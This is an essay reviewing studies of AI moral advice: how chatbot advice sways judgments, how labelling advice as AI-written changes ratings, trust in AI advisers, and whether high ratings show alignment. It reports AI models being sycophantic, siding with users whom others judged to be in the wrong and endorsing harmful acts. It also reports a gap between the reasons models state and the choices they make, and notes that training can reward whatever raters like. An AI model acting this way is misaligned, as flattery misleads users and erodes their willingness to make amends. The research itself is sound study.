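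The effect on ordinary readers is probably smaller, because the analysis left out people who couldn't remember the advice, and they had presumably paid less attention to it. The study also had no control group that read no advice, so the results don't show whether the arguments for and against were equally persuasive. The researchers measured whether advice changed people's judgments, not whether people thought it was good. Someone unsure about a hard dilemma may reasonably give some weight to another view without thinking it is well argued.

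Of the participants, 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Only 67% thought the other participants would have done so, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

The 80% figure does not by itself show that people underestimated the influence. Suppose half of them would have approved of the sacrifice without advice, and reading an argument changed that share to 70% in one group and 30% in the other. The gap would be 40 points, but only one person in five would have changed their mind, so 80% could truthfully say they had not.

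Krügel and colleagues had better evidence. They worked out what each participant claimed they would have judged without advice. If the people who changed their minds had recognised that they had done so, these claimed judgments should have been the same whichever advice participants had read. But the claimed judgments differed with the advice in all four comparisons (p < 0.01 in each), and in three of them the gap was not detectably smaller than the gap between the actual judgments. Many people had apparently adopted the advice and mistaken it for their own opinion.

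In a follow-up by the same researchers, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice changed people's judgments whether or not it included an argument. This makes it less likely that people in the first experiment were persuaded by the reasons they were given.

However, people don't follow all advice equally. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced people about as much as an expert's. But it influenced decisions based on negative emotions less, and had no detectable effect when it recommended taking a small reward immediately. People may have resisted because they saw that the advice was poor, or because their preferences were already firm.

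### How often models side with users who are in the wrong

The trolley experiment used an unusual dilemma and a very early version of ChatGPT. Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and her colleagues have studied a more common problem, in which a model takes the side of a user who describes a quarrel. This is a form of sycophancy. Earlier work mostly measured sycophancy with checkable claims, such as whether a model agrees with a user who thinks Nice is the capital of France. Cheng's team defines *social* sycophancy as protecting the user's self-image too much, by approving of what they did or avoiding criticism of it.

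*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models' replies with human replies to 3,027 requests for advice, some of which came from Howe and colleagues' study of newspaper columnists. GPT-4o labelled the replies, and the researchers checked a sample of its labels against their own. The models offered emotional validation in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for the humans, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, compared with 60%. Models therefore tend to write what a person in difficulty would like to read, which might help explain their high ratings. Their advice may still have been right, since validation can be kind and a user's framing can be accurate.

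To find cases where approval would be a mistake, the team used r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers vote on each other's answers. One person had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. The most popular reply was that this was wrong, because visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

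*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of the posts. In an earlier test of eight models, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that this rate ranged from 18% to 65% across models.

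The 51% is hard to interpret alone. The models could answer only that the poster was or was not at fault, so random guessing would clear half of the posters. A model might also have different moral standards from Reddit's users. *ELEPHANT* deals with both problems by testing consistency. The researchers took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the poster, and used GPT-4o to retell each story from the other person's side. On average, the models cleared both people in 48% of the pairs of original and retold posts. Random guessing would do so in only 25%, and a model with unusual but consistent standards of blame should usually fault one of the two.

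Some of the cases where a model cleared both people may still reflect leniency rather than flattery. In many quarrels neither person has behaved badly, and the models could not answer that nobody was at fault. Researchers could tell leniency from flattery by asking about the same quarrel as an outsider, since a lenient model would still clear both people.

*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the worst thing the narrator did, a model may be right to clear the narrator. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Wang also found a lower rate in DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before answering, than in its V3 (49% against 66%).

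Cheng's team also tested chatbots on more than 6,000 one-sentence statements in which people mentioned doing something harmful or irresponsible. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) gives the example of someone who kept a person waiting on a video call for half an hour to watch them suffer, and reports that chatbots endorsed such behaviour 47% of the time. That percentage covers only replies that took an explicit position. A typical model took one in only 1,432 replies, so explicit endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies. Other replies may have approved implicitly, for instance by giving practical help without comment.

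The researchers tested these models between March and August 2025, and newer ones may do better. When the work appeared in *Science* in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent efforts to reduce sycophancy, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

### How people rate the flattering answer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues then ran two experiments to find out how such answers affect people. In the first, 804 participants read one of four posts from the forum and imagined that they had written it. The forum's top comment on each post blamed the poster, and GPT-4o did not. Half of the participants read GPT-4o's reply, and the other half read a reply in the same style that used the forum's arguments to tell them they were in the wrong.

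In the second experiment, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict of their own, such as one about excluding somebody, and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were among people who received the approving replies.

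| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise, make amends or change | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The first experiment provides the most direct evidence in this research that people can rate incorrect advice above correct advice. The two replies to each post had the same style but gave opposite verdicts. Participants rated the reply that contradicted the forum's judgment higher, trusted the AI that wrote it more, and were more willing to consult that AI again. In the comparisons of models with columnists or students, nobody had established which text was right, so the ratings could not be compared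 with correctness.

The preference was fairly weak, though, and many people evidently gave good ratings to an AI that criticised them. In the second experiment, the approving replies scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.66). That interval implies a Cohen's d of about 0.33, so if one user of each version were picked at random, the user of the approving version would give the higher rating only about 59% of the time.

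Participants also didn't seem to realise that the approving version was biased. They called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving version. The verdict affected how far people thought they were in the right, but a friendlier tone did not. In the published version of the work, which involved about 2,400 people, delivering the same content more neutrally made no difference either, according to ScienceAlert. The approving version also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason its users were less willing to apologise.

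Richter (2026), in *Limitations of Computational Morality*, argues that people need resistance to develop critical judgment, and that good friends and teachers provide this resistance by questioning their ideas. On this view, people's satisfaction with advice is a particularly poor guide to its value when they have done something wrong. But resistance helps only if it has some basis, and the disapproving version in the second experiment condemned all users, including any who had behaved well.

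### Whose verdict and whose ratings

Because that instruction meant neither version was neutral, the second experiment can't show whether the approving version made people more self-righteous, the disapproving one made them doubt themselves, or both. Nobody had judged who was at fault in these real conflicts, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may have been making a mistake or may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured people's intentions just after the conversation, not what they later did.

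In the first experiment, the researchers treated the forum's verdict as correct and took that verdict from the top comment. A comment can reach the top even if many readers disagree with it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the human responses in their data probably reflect American norms. They chose the four posts because GPT-4o and the forum disagreed about them, which may have favoured cases where the post's author had a reasonable defence.

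The experiment has a deeper limit because the forum's verdict is itself a kind of rating. Readers who weren't involved in the quarrel voted for the comment they liked best, and that comment blamed the post's author. The experiment compares their preferences with those of people who imagine being the one accused. It shows that the two groups can prefer opposite advice, but not that uninvolved readers prefer wrong advice, since their preference defines which advice counts as right.

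This matters for the comparison studies, whose raters mostly read about strangers' problems. A reader with no personal stake has no reason to want the man with the rubbish bags cleared of blame. The clearest exception is Terwiesch and Meincke's study, in which raters imagined that they had written the letters to *The Ethicist*, much as Cheng's participants did with the posts. But people who write to that column often ask what to do about somebody else's behaviour, so an adviser can agree with them without excusing any wrongdoing.

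*ELEPHANT* provides weak evidence that flattery also appeals to people who aren't defending themselves. It examined datasets of paired answers that developers use to train models on people's preferences, and found that the preferred answer tended to be the more sycophantic one. But some of the people choosing may have been judging replies to their own questions, so this doesn't settle how a disinterested reader would choose.

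### Planting an error

A more controlled test would start with a good reply and introduce a known mistake. One version of the advice about the sister's loan could contain the false claim about written contracts. Another could leave out a fact the man mentions in passing in his letter, that she had borrowed the money herself and was still paying interest on it. Each participant would read and rate one version, without being warned that it might contain a mistake.

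If the original scored 5.0 out of 7 and a version with an error scored 4.9, most readers would have either missed the error or not cared about it. Asking them afterwards to list the reply's faults would help to show which. The researchers would also need to test versions with harmless changes of similar length, in case any editing made the text worse. Half of the participants could read the reply as outsiders and half as if they were the man himself. If only the second group forgave errors in his favour, self-interest would be the likely cause.

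Krügel and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing whether people prefer correct advice, since one of the two opposing conclusions about each trolley dilemma must be wrong. But nobody can say which, and the researchers didn't ask participants to rate the advice. It would be better to start with advice that contains false claims or omits facts, because researchers can identify these errors without first settling the moral question.

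### Clear cases and disputed ones

There is a good argument that people rate correct advice higher when the right answer is clear. Most readers already know that forging a receipt is wrong, so they will mark down a reply that recommends it, however warmly it is written. Kilov and colleagues' lay raters were able to penalise Claude for picking out the wrong features of a case. The moral Turing tests did not check this directly, because they mostly paired texts that reached the same sensible verdict. For example, both the student and GPT-4 condemned the robber in Aharoni and colleagues' robbery scenario.

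Averaging many readers' ratings can make them more reliable, but only if the typical reader is more often right than wrong. If each of 101 independent readers has a 60% chance of preferring the better reply, the majority will prefer it about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because the worse reply is more pleasant to read, the majority will be right about 2% of the time, and recruiting more readers would make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

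In this invented example, a correct reply scores 5.0 on a seven-point scale. A second reply is wrong but more agreeable, and readers give it 0.6 points more for that. When the case is clear, they notice the mistake and deduct 2 points, so the wrong reply scores 3.6. Few notice it when the case is disputed, so the average deduction is only 0.3 and the wrong reply scores 5.3, higher than the correct one.

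| | Clear case | Disputed case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reply | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Agreeable but wrong reply | 5.0 + 0.6 − 2.0 = 3.6 | 5.0 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 5.3 |

If half of a study's dilemmas are clear, the wrong replies average 4.45 and the correct ones 5.0. The researchers might conclude that people prefer correct advice, although people preferred the wrong reply in every disputed case. If only one dilemma in ten is clear, the wrong replies average 5.13, higher than the correct ones. The result reverses when about 18% of the dilemmas are clear. Letters to advice columns are mostly about disputed questions, so a study that uses them is more exposed to this problem than one that uses clear cases such as armed robbery.

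Cheng's first experiment is some evidence against the idea that people prefer correct advice when the case is clear. Participants preferred the wrong reply to posts on which, according to Cheng and her colleagues, the human verdict was a consensus. But those participants were imagining themselves as the accused, and a post's top comment doesn't show how divided its other readers were.

It would be better to sort the cases by how the votes were spread. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, did this to find divisive posts on the same forum, keeping only those on which no verdict had more than 60% of the votes. Researchers could collect blind ratings for divisive and near-unanimous posts separately and see whether people prefer the more agreeable reply more often on the divisive ones. They would still need another standard of correctness for the divisive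 posts, such as factual accuracy or consistency between the two sides of the quarrel.

Models often avoid taking a position on such questions. Ayad and Mitra used their divisive posts to generate 690 requests for a judgment, which they gave to four models. None refused to help, but three offered thoughts about the situation more often than a verdict. Both the man and his sister could be pleased with a reply like that, and it would contain no verdict to mark as right or wrong.

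## What changes when people are told the advice comes from AI

People who ask ChatGPT for moral advice know that a machine will answer. Most raters in the comparisons described so far did not know who had written the texts, so their scores are poor evidence of how people treat advice they know comes from AI. Garcia and colleagues' raters agreed more with texts they believed a human had written, but to test whether such beliefs affect their ratings, researchers have to choose at random who is told the source.

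### Choices with and without labels

In the main experiment of their 2026 paper, Meincke and colleagues told some participants which advice came from AI. The paper is a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected the data. They recruited 658 laypeople through Prolific and analysed the answers of 642. Each participant read five of the twenty letters to *The Ethicist* from the pilot study and imagined having written them. One group saw only the letters. A second group also saw Appiah's and GPT-4's replies, with a line above each that truthfully gave its source. A third group saw the same replies without those lines.

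| Participants | What they saw | What they chose between | Chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | Letters only | Getting advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 27.4% |
| 211 | Letters and labelled replies | Which reply was more useful | 46.8% |
| 212 | Letters and unlabelled replies | Which reply was more useful | 53.7% |

The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the 6.9-point difference between them is the effect of the labels. The odds ratio is 1.38 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.73), and the interval corresponds to a difference of roughly 2 to 12 percentage points. On the best estimate, the labels reduced the number of times people chose GPT-4's text by about an eighth.

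Participants in these two groups also scored each reply for usefulness from 1 to 7. The coefficients of the researchers' statistical model imply these averages:

| Writer | Labelled | Unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Appiah | 5.18 | 4.94 |
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 5.05 |

Appiah led by 0.28 points when participants knew the sources (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.41). When they did not, GPT-4 led by 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant. (A note under the paper's table implies that the 0.28 favours AI, but the text and variable coding show that it favours Appiah.) Even Appiah's lead was small, with a Cohen's d of 0.18, which means that a randomly chosen score for Appiah would beat a randomly chosen score for GPT-4 about 55% of the time.

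The labels lowered GPT-4's average by 0.15 points and raised Appiah's by 0.24. GPT-4's drop was not statistically significant by itself. Participants may therefore have responded to the human expert's standing at least as much as to the machine's. The experiment can't separate these two reactions, because participants saw labels on both replies or on neither. Giving each participant a single reply, with or without a label, would show how much of the effect is aversion to AI.

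In the study by Meincke and colleagues, the human received 72.6%, 53.2% and 46.3% of choices in the three groups. The abstract describes this as a fall in algorithm aversion, but people in the last group didn't know which reply a machine wrote, so they couldn't have rejected it out of aversion to machines. The 46.3% who chose Appiah's text preferred it. Aversion could explain only the extra 6.9 points in the group that saw the replies labelled.

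### Whether reading the advice reduced the aversion

The difference between the first two groups is much larger, at 19.4 points. Meincke and colleagues mainly attribute it to participants seeing how good the AI's advice was. But the two groups also answered different questions. The first said whom they would rather get advice from, while the second said which of two texts was more useful. Someone can prefer to consult a person and still find the AI's reply better in a particular case. In Howe and colleagues' survey, for example, most participants preferred ChatGPT's text, but 77% still wanted a human adviser. Meincke and colleagues list this problem among their limitations and note that the question they asked the second and third groups departed from the registered wording.

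A fourth group could have read the labelled replies and then said whom they would rather consult, which would have separated the effect of reading the advice from the effect of changing the question. If 35% of that group had chosen AI, reading the advice would account for 7.6 of the 19.4 points and the change of question for the other 11.8. If 45% had chosen AI, reading the advice would account for 17.6 points.

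The content of the replies probably mattered too, not only the change of question. On most of the twenty letters, participants who had seen the replies chose AI more often than those who had seen only the letter. On four they chose it less often, including one about moving strangers' unattended beach gear and one about paying admission to a Confederate historical site. The change of question was the same for every letter, so it does not easily explain this difference.

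Meincke and colleagues note that these four letters were less emotional than others, such as those about infidelity, and that Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract. They noticed these features only after seeing the results, and the two occurred together, so either or neither may be the cause. The effect of the labels had no such exceptions.

A programming error also removed the attention checks that should have followed each letter, so the only check left was a question at the start, in which participants added three and two. Careless answers pull every percentage towards 50, so the error probably made the differences look smaller. If one answer in ten was random, a true label effect of 7.7 points would appear as 6.9.

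### Distrust of the adviser and distrust of the advice

A label can change what people think of an adviser as well as a text. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) studied this with scripted advice attributed to either a human expert or an AI. Their first two studies each had about 1,000 participants in Britain. In one dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers in a cellar, and someone must decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find the others. The adviser either took the utilitarian position and recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, or rejected it because killing is wrong.

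Participants trusted the AI less than the human in both studies, although the wording of the advice was the same. They were less willing to rely on it for other questions and said they would blame people more for following its advice. The test statistics imply a gap in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations in each study. Participants still tended to rate the AI above the midpoint of the trust scale.

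The kind of advice also mattered. In dilemmas like the one about the baby, participants had less trust in an adviser who recommended the sacrifice. But they trusted the utilitarian adviser more when the death was only a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people to a room with one. Most participants approved of diverting the gas.

The second study added dilemmas about helping people, such as a father choosing between a charity that saves children abroad and a guide dog for a child at his son's school. Participants again trusted the utilitarian adviser less, but mostly because they disagreed with the advice. Only 22% favoured the utilitarian option in these dilemmas. Once the researchers adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice, the difference in trust disappeared for the dilemmas about helping but remained for those about killing.

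People therefore seem to distrust both AI advisers and advisers who recommend killing for the greater good. If they especially distrusted utilitarian AI advisers, utilitarian advice would reduce trust in an AI more than in a human. Neither study found a significant difference of this kind (p = 0.059 and p = 0.129). In the second study's dilemmas about killing, utilitarian advice reduced trust in the human adviser more than in the AI after the adjustment for agreement.

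This may be because people expect machines to be utilitarian. In a further study by Myers and Everett, 377 participants compared four advisers without knowing which were human. The advisers judged three versions of a story in which someone can stop a bomb only by killing a colleague:

- The first adviser always recommended the killing.
- The second never did.
- The third changed to recommending it when the number of people saved rose from five to about 1,000.
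- The fourth changed when the person deciding was a woman instead of a man.

When asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one who always recommended the killing, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Participants trusted the adviser who never recommended it more than any other, including the one whose advice depended on the number of lives at stake.

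The expectation is only partly accurate. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. But the older models in Garcia and colleagues' study were no more likely than people to endorse sacrificing one person for several. A reader who sees an AI label may therefore expect a recommendation that the text doesn't contain.

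Myers and Everett also asked participants whether they expected to agree with the adviser about a different moral problem. Participants who agreed with a human's advice tended to expect further agreement, but this tendency was weaker among those who agreed with an AI's advice. The researchers suggest that people regard good advice from an AI as more of a fluke than good advice from a human. If so, one good reply from GPT-4 may not make people much more willing to consult it again. This is another reason to doubt that the 19.4 points measure a lasting change of attitude.

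### A robot adviser for military cadets

People may distrust an adviser and still change their minds after hearing its advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 American military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months in a command-and-control simulation. The assistant gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. It was a humanlike robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

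Afterwards, the cadets considered an imaginary war and chose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. About six million people would die in total if all the civilians were saved, and about four million if all the soldiers were saved. The cadets first chose without advice. They chose again after their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and a third time after the same assistant advised them to minimise civilian deaths.

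| Assistant | Changed after the first advice | Of these, changed again after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20 of 41 (49%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Human | 10 of 21 (48%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Tossell and colleagues conclude that robots can influence moral judgments as effectively as humans can. The percentages after the first advice are nearly identical, but with so few cadets the margin of error on the difference is about 26 points either way, so the robot could have been much more or much less influential than the person. The researchers planned to test whether the two effects were close enough to count as equivalent, but they do not report the result.

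The study also lacked a group that made three choices without any advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because the researchers asked again. Repeated asking is unlikely to explain everything, because all the cadets who changed their answers after the second piece of advice moved in the direction it recommended. By the end, 19 cadets gave more protection to civilians than they had at first and only one gave less, so the second piece of advice seems to have done more than cancel the effect of the first. But many cadets had favoured civilians from the start, which may have made the second recommendation easier to accept.

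In their written explanations, cadets advised by the robot often questioned whether a machine could judge moral matters. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Another called the robot "useful for intel" but did not particularly trust its advice. Cadets advised by a human criticised that person instead. One wrote "He's an idiot", and another could not remember who the assistant was.

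Few cadets said they had simply done what the assistant told them. Those who accepted the first recommendation more often said they did so because it meant the fewest deaths. A cadet can compare four million deaths with six million without trusting the assistant that pointed out the difference. This may be how an adviser influences people who distrust it, but Tossell and colleagues do not report how many of the cadets who expressed distrust also changed their answers.

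### Asking, rating and being influenced

These studies measure three different things, which researchers and journalists often group together as trust.

| Measure | What researchers find out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to ask | Whom people would rather consult | 27.4% chose AI over a human expert |
| Rating of a text | Which reply people find more useful | Labels lowered the AI's share from 53.7% to 46.8% |
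| Influence | Whether advice changes people's judgments | 49% of cadets changed after a robot's advice and 48% after a human's |

The headline of ISPR's *People struggle to distinguish human and AI ethical advice, trust both* (2026), a repost of an article from Knowledge at Wharton, is an example of the confusion. The Wharton experiment measured preferences and perceived usefulness rather than trust, and people who had not seen any advice usually wanted a human adviser. Myers and Everett asked directly about trust, but in the adviser rather than the advice, so their measure is closer to willingness to consult the adviser than to a rating of the advice.

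The first two measures can differ because people want more from an adviser than useful text. A woman who has discovered an affair may want to talk to someone who knows what betrayal feels like, even if she thinks a chatbot's reply is better organised. Influence can differ from both because advice can affect people who dislike it. A reply that annoys her may still remind her that her children will hear about the affair from somebody.

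A larger study, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), found the same pattern among 6,896 people in 12 countries. They generally trusted human advisers more than AI, but still tended to move their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties instead of the greater good.

It is less clear whether an AI's reasons persuade people. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), which used 18 dilemmas, AI recommendations with reasons influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans, and recommendations without reasons influenced them less. But *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, found that reasons made no difference, whether the researchers attributed the advice to a chatbot or a human adviser. If reasons make no difference, people may be using the advice as an excuse to stop thinking about a hard choice,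 or may assume that the adviser has some grounds for it.

Labelling advice as AI-generated also seems to do little to protect people from bad advice. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) found that people behaved more dishonestly after reading advice that encouraged dishonesty. According to the Rotterdam School of Management, telling participants that the advice came from AI did not change their behaviour.

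Stronger warnings have had small effects, mostly on people's opinions of the AI. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on an AI that flattered its users, with 2,610 participants. A plain statement that the system was an AI made no detectable difference, perhaps because participants had already assumed it was one. A warning that the system was sycophantic lowered their trust in its morals by 0.18 standard deviations. A warning about the effects of sycophancy lowered that trust by 0.16 and their ratings of the replies' quality by 0.14. Neither warning made people feel less understood by the AI, and the labels had little effect on how much its advice influenced them.

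### Whether people should know the source first

Meincke and colleagues warn that "premature disclosure of its machine origin" might limit the use of good ethical advice, particularly when people are new to it. They suggest that organisations could present AI recommendations alongside human experts' opinions and let people consider the arguments before learning which came from AI. They add that this would raise difficult questions about manipulation and fairness.

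Withholding the source of advice at first has some merit. Teachers sometimes mark exams without seeing names so that a student's reputation doesn't affect the grade. A hospital ethics committee might also judge a good argument more fairly if its members didn't yet know that a machine had produced it. They would still learn the source before making their decision.

The analogy with exams is weaker for someone who asks for personal advice. Students know the marking is anonymous and can see why it benefits them, but an advice-seeker who assumes a person wrote the reply has not agreed to have its source hidden. She may have described her marriage in detail because she thought a counsellor would read it, and learning the truth afterwards would not undo that disclosure.

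The source of advice can also affect how far people should rely on it. They can check whether an argument makes sense, but they may be unable to tell whether the adviser has overlooked something or tends to flatter them. If GPT-4's advice reflects a "cultural average", as Appiah suggested, a member of a small religious community who wants advice that takes her tradition seriously has good reason to want to know its source before accepting it. People who rate the same text lower once they know a machine wrote it are therefore not necessarily irrational.

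Telling people after they have read the advice may be too late. Many of Krügel and colleagues' participants adopted a chatbot's view and mistook it for their own, and people who do this may see no reason to reconsider when they learn the source. Even telling people in advance may not make them cautious enough. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) found in *Zombies in the Loop?* that people trusted an algorithm's ethical advice even after learning things about it that warranted distrust.

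The argument for delay also holds only if wider use of the advice would be good. If the advice is often wrong in ways that readers miss, slower adoption could do more good than harm.

Labels may make little practical difference. They reduced GPT-4's share of the choices by only about seven points, so concealing the source would gain little, and the studies of dishonest and sycophantic advice suggest that disclosure offers little protection. The best argument for disclosure is therefore that people are entitled to know who is advising them about their own lives. Someone deciding whether to tell her family about a parent's abuse may care whether another person has thought about her letter, even if knowing would not change what she does. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless this is obvious.

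## Whether beating humans in ratings is evidence of alignment

Someone who learns that a chatbot wrote the moral advice they liked best may conclude that it has good values, and perhaps that they could trust it with more than advice. AI researchers define alignment in several ways. In the sense relevant here, a system is aligned if acceptable values guide its conduct, including what it does when nobody has asked for its moral opinion. Few researchers state outright that a model has good values because people rate its moral advice above humans' advice. But Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026), that recent studies had "led a lot of researchers to say that these models have moral expertise".

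### The case for the inference

The ratings are evidence of an ability that machine ethics researchers long thought hard to build. Zhu and Lazar recall that researchers used to consider writing a moral theory into code, having a machine infer values from people's choices, or finding a machine equivalent of the way humans learn morality. MedEthEx, which learned a rule from an ethicist's verdicts, handled only one dilemma. Delphi, a later program trained on many ordinary people's moral judgments, accepted questions about anything but could be misled by their wording. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, it judged that "performing genocide" was wrong but that doing so "if it creates jobs" was okay. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes early systems as so poor that even minimal moral competence seemed a hopeless aim until developers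 began training models to follow instructions.

GPT-4's replies to readers of *The Ethicist* in Terwiesch and Meincke's study are very different from this. For example, it told the man with the hidden trust fund that his spouse might have chosen to work less. It identified and expressed a consideration that readers could recognise as important, in reply to a letter it had not seen before.

The ability to recognize moral questions helps a system behave well, in addition to helping it give good advice. A system that can't tell that emptying an old man's bank account raises a moral question will avoid doing it only by luck or because someone has written a rule against it. For a chatbot that only answers questions, giving advice is most of its conduct, so if its advice is good, it is already acting well in the main way it can.

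Developers might also use a model's ability to recognise good moral reasoning to improve how models behave. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a model with this ability could grade the reasoning of a model in training. They say current models have a "capability overhang", meaning moral understanding that training has not yet turned into behaviour.

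### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Knowing which moral considerations matter is different from being motivated by them, and the ratings measure at most the knowledge. A con artist, for example, may understand exactly what his victim would regard as a betrayal and use that understanding to avoid suspicion. Snoswell and colleagues also draw this distinction, and they write that models' moral understanding "far exceed[s]" their moral behaviour. They cite two earlier papers on alignment failures for this claim and did not measure the gap.

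MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a related study in which Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 one questionnaire about general moral values and another about specific acts. In humans, answers about general values explain 17% to 38% of the variation in answers about specific acts. In the models, they explained 1% to 10%. Knowing that one of these models endorsed fairness would therefore have done very little to help predict how harshly it judged a cheat. However, both models are old, both questionnaires record stated judgments rather than behavior, and even in humans most of the variation remains unexplained.

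Someone who takes high ratings as evidence of alignment could reply that the gap between knowing and doing is mainly a human problem. A man who knows that an affair is wrong may have one anyway because he wants to, and it is unclear what comparable motive a language model would have. This reply is somewhat persuasive for a chatbot that answers one letter asking for advice. It is less persuasive for a system that developers have rewarded for finishing tasks, because that training could also lead it to act against moral considerations it can state.

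### Stated reasons and choices in thirteen models

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for a gap between the reasons models give and the choices they make. They put six well-known dilemmas to 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. In one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. They used three prompts, which asked for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or an answer in the role of a moral philosopher, and collected more than 600 responses.

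They then classified the reasoning on a scale devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At stages 1 and 2, people reason about punishment and self-interest. At stages 3 and 4, they reason about other people's expectations and about rules, and at stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles such as rights and human dignity.

| Stage | Models' responses | Typical human figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
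| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

Models reasoned at the top two stages 86% of the time, compared with about 20% for humans. Even the smallest model, with eight billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned from training how mature moral reasoning sounds without developing the reasoning itself.

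Reasons and choices were still linked overall, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. But in some models, most clearly GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, the researchers found high-stage reasons paired with choices they considered typical of stages 3 and 4. The gap was smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B, two large models trained to reason before answering.

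If models often chose against their own stated reasons, readers who rated only the reasons would learn little about the models' values. But the study by Kasat and colleagues is weak evidence that models do this. Other language models assigned the Kohlberg stages, and no human checked the assignments. The three judge models gave similar averages, between 5.35 and 5.47, but they could still have disagreed about individual answers. Kasat and colleagues also concede that their argument may be partly circular, because reasoning at Kohlberg's highest stages resembles the answers that developers reward in training.

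The way the researchers coded choices is a bigger problem. They sorted choices into rule-breaking and rule-following, and expected high-stage reasoning to go with breaking rules on principle. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can reason at the same stage for opposite choices. For example, someone who tells a dying patient the truth out of respect for her dignity follows a rule for a high-stage reason. Nearly all the models followed the rule in the dilemma about a doctor's honesty, and nearly all broke it in the trolley dilemma. This also counts against the researchers' claim that models produce the same kind of answer whatever the problem.

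The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The percentages in the main text imply an average stage of 5.12, but the mean of the 13 models' averages is 5.38. According to the appendix, only Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4o gave any stage 4 answers, each in about 11% of cases. Stage 4 answers would then make up less than 2% of the total, not the reported 10%.

Harvard's Ash Center describes models that called tragic trade-offs difficult and then resolved them in almost exactly the same way each time, whereas people who are truly undecided choose roughly at random. The researchers call this "shedding crocodile tears". It suggests that a model's expressions of doubt are a poor guide to how it will choose, but it doesn't show that the choices are bad. A person can also find a decision painful and make it the same way every time, as a doctor may dread telling patients the truth but always do so.

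### Training for approval

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare possible answers to the same request, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training should therefore produce high ratings whether or not it also produces good values. Arnold and Scheutz worried that a machine could pass a moral Turing test by deceiving its judges, but a chatbot could pass without intending to deceive anyone if its training favours whatever judges like.

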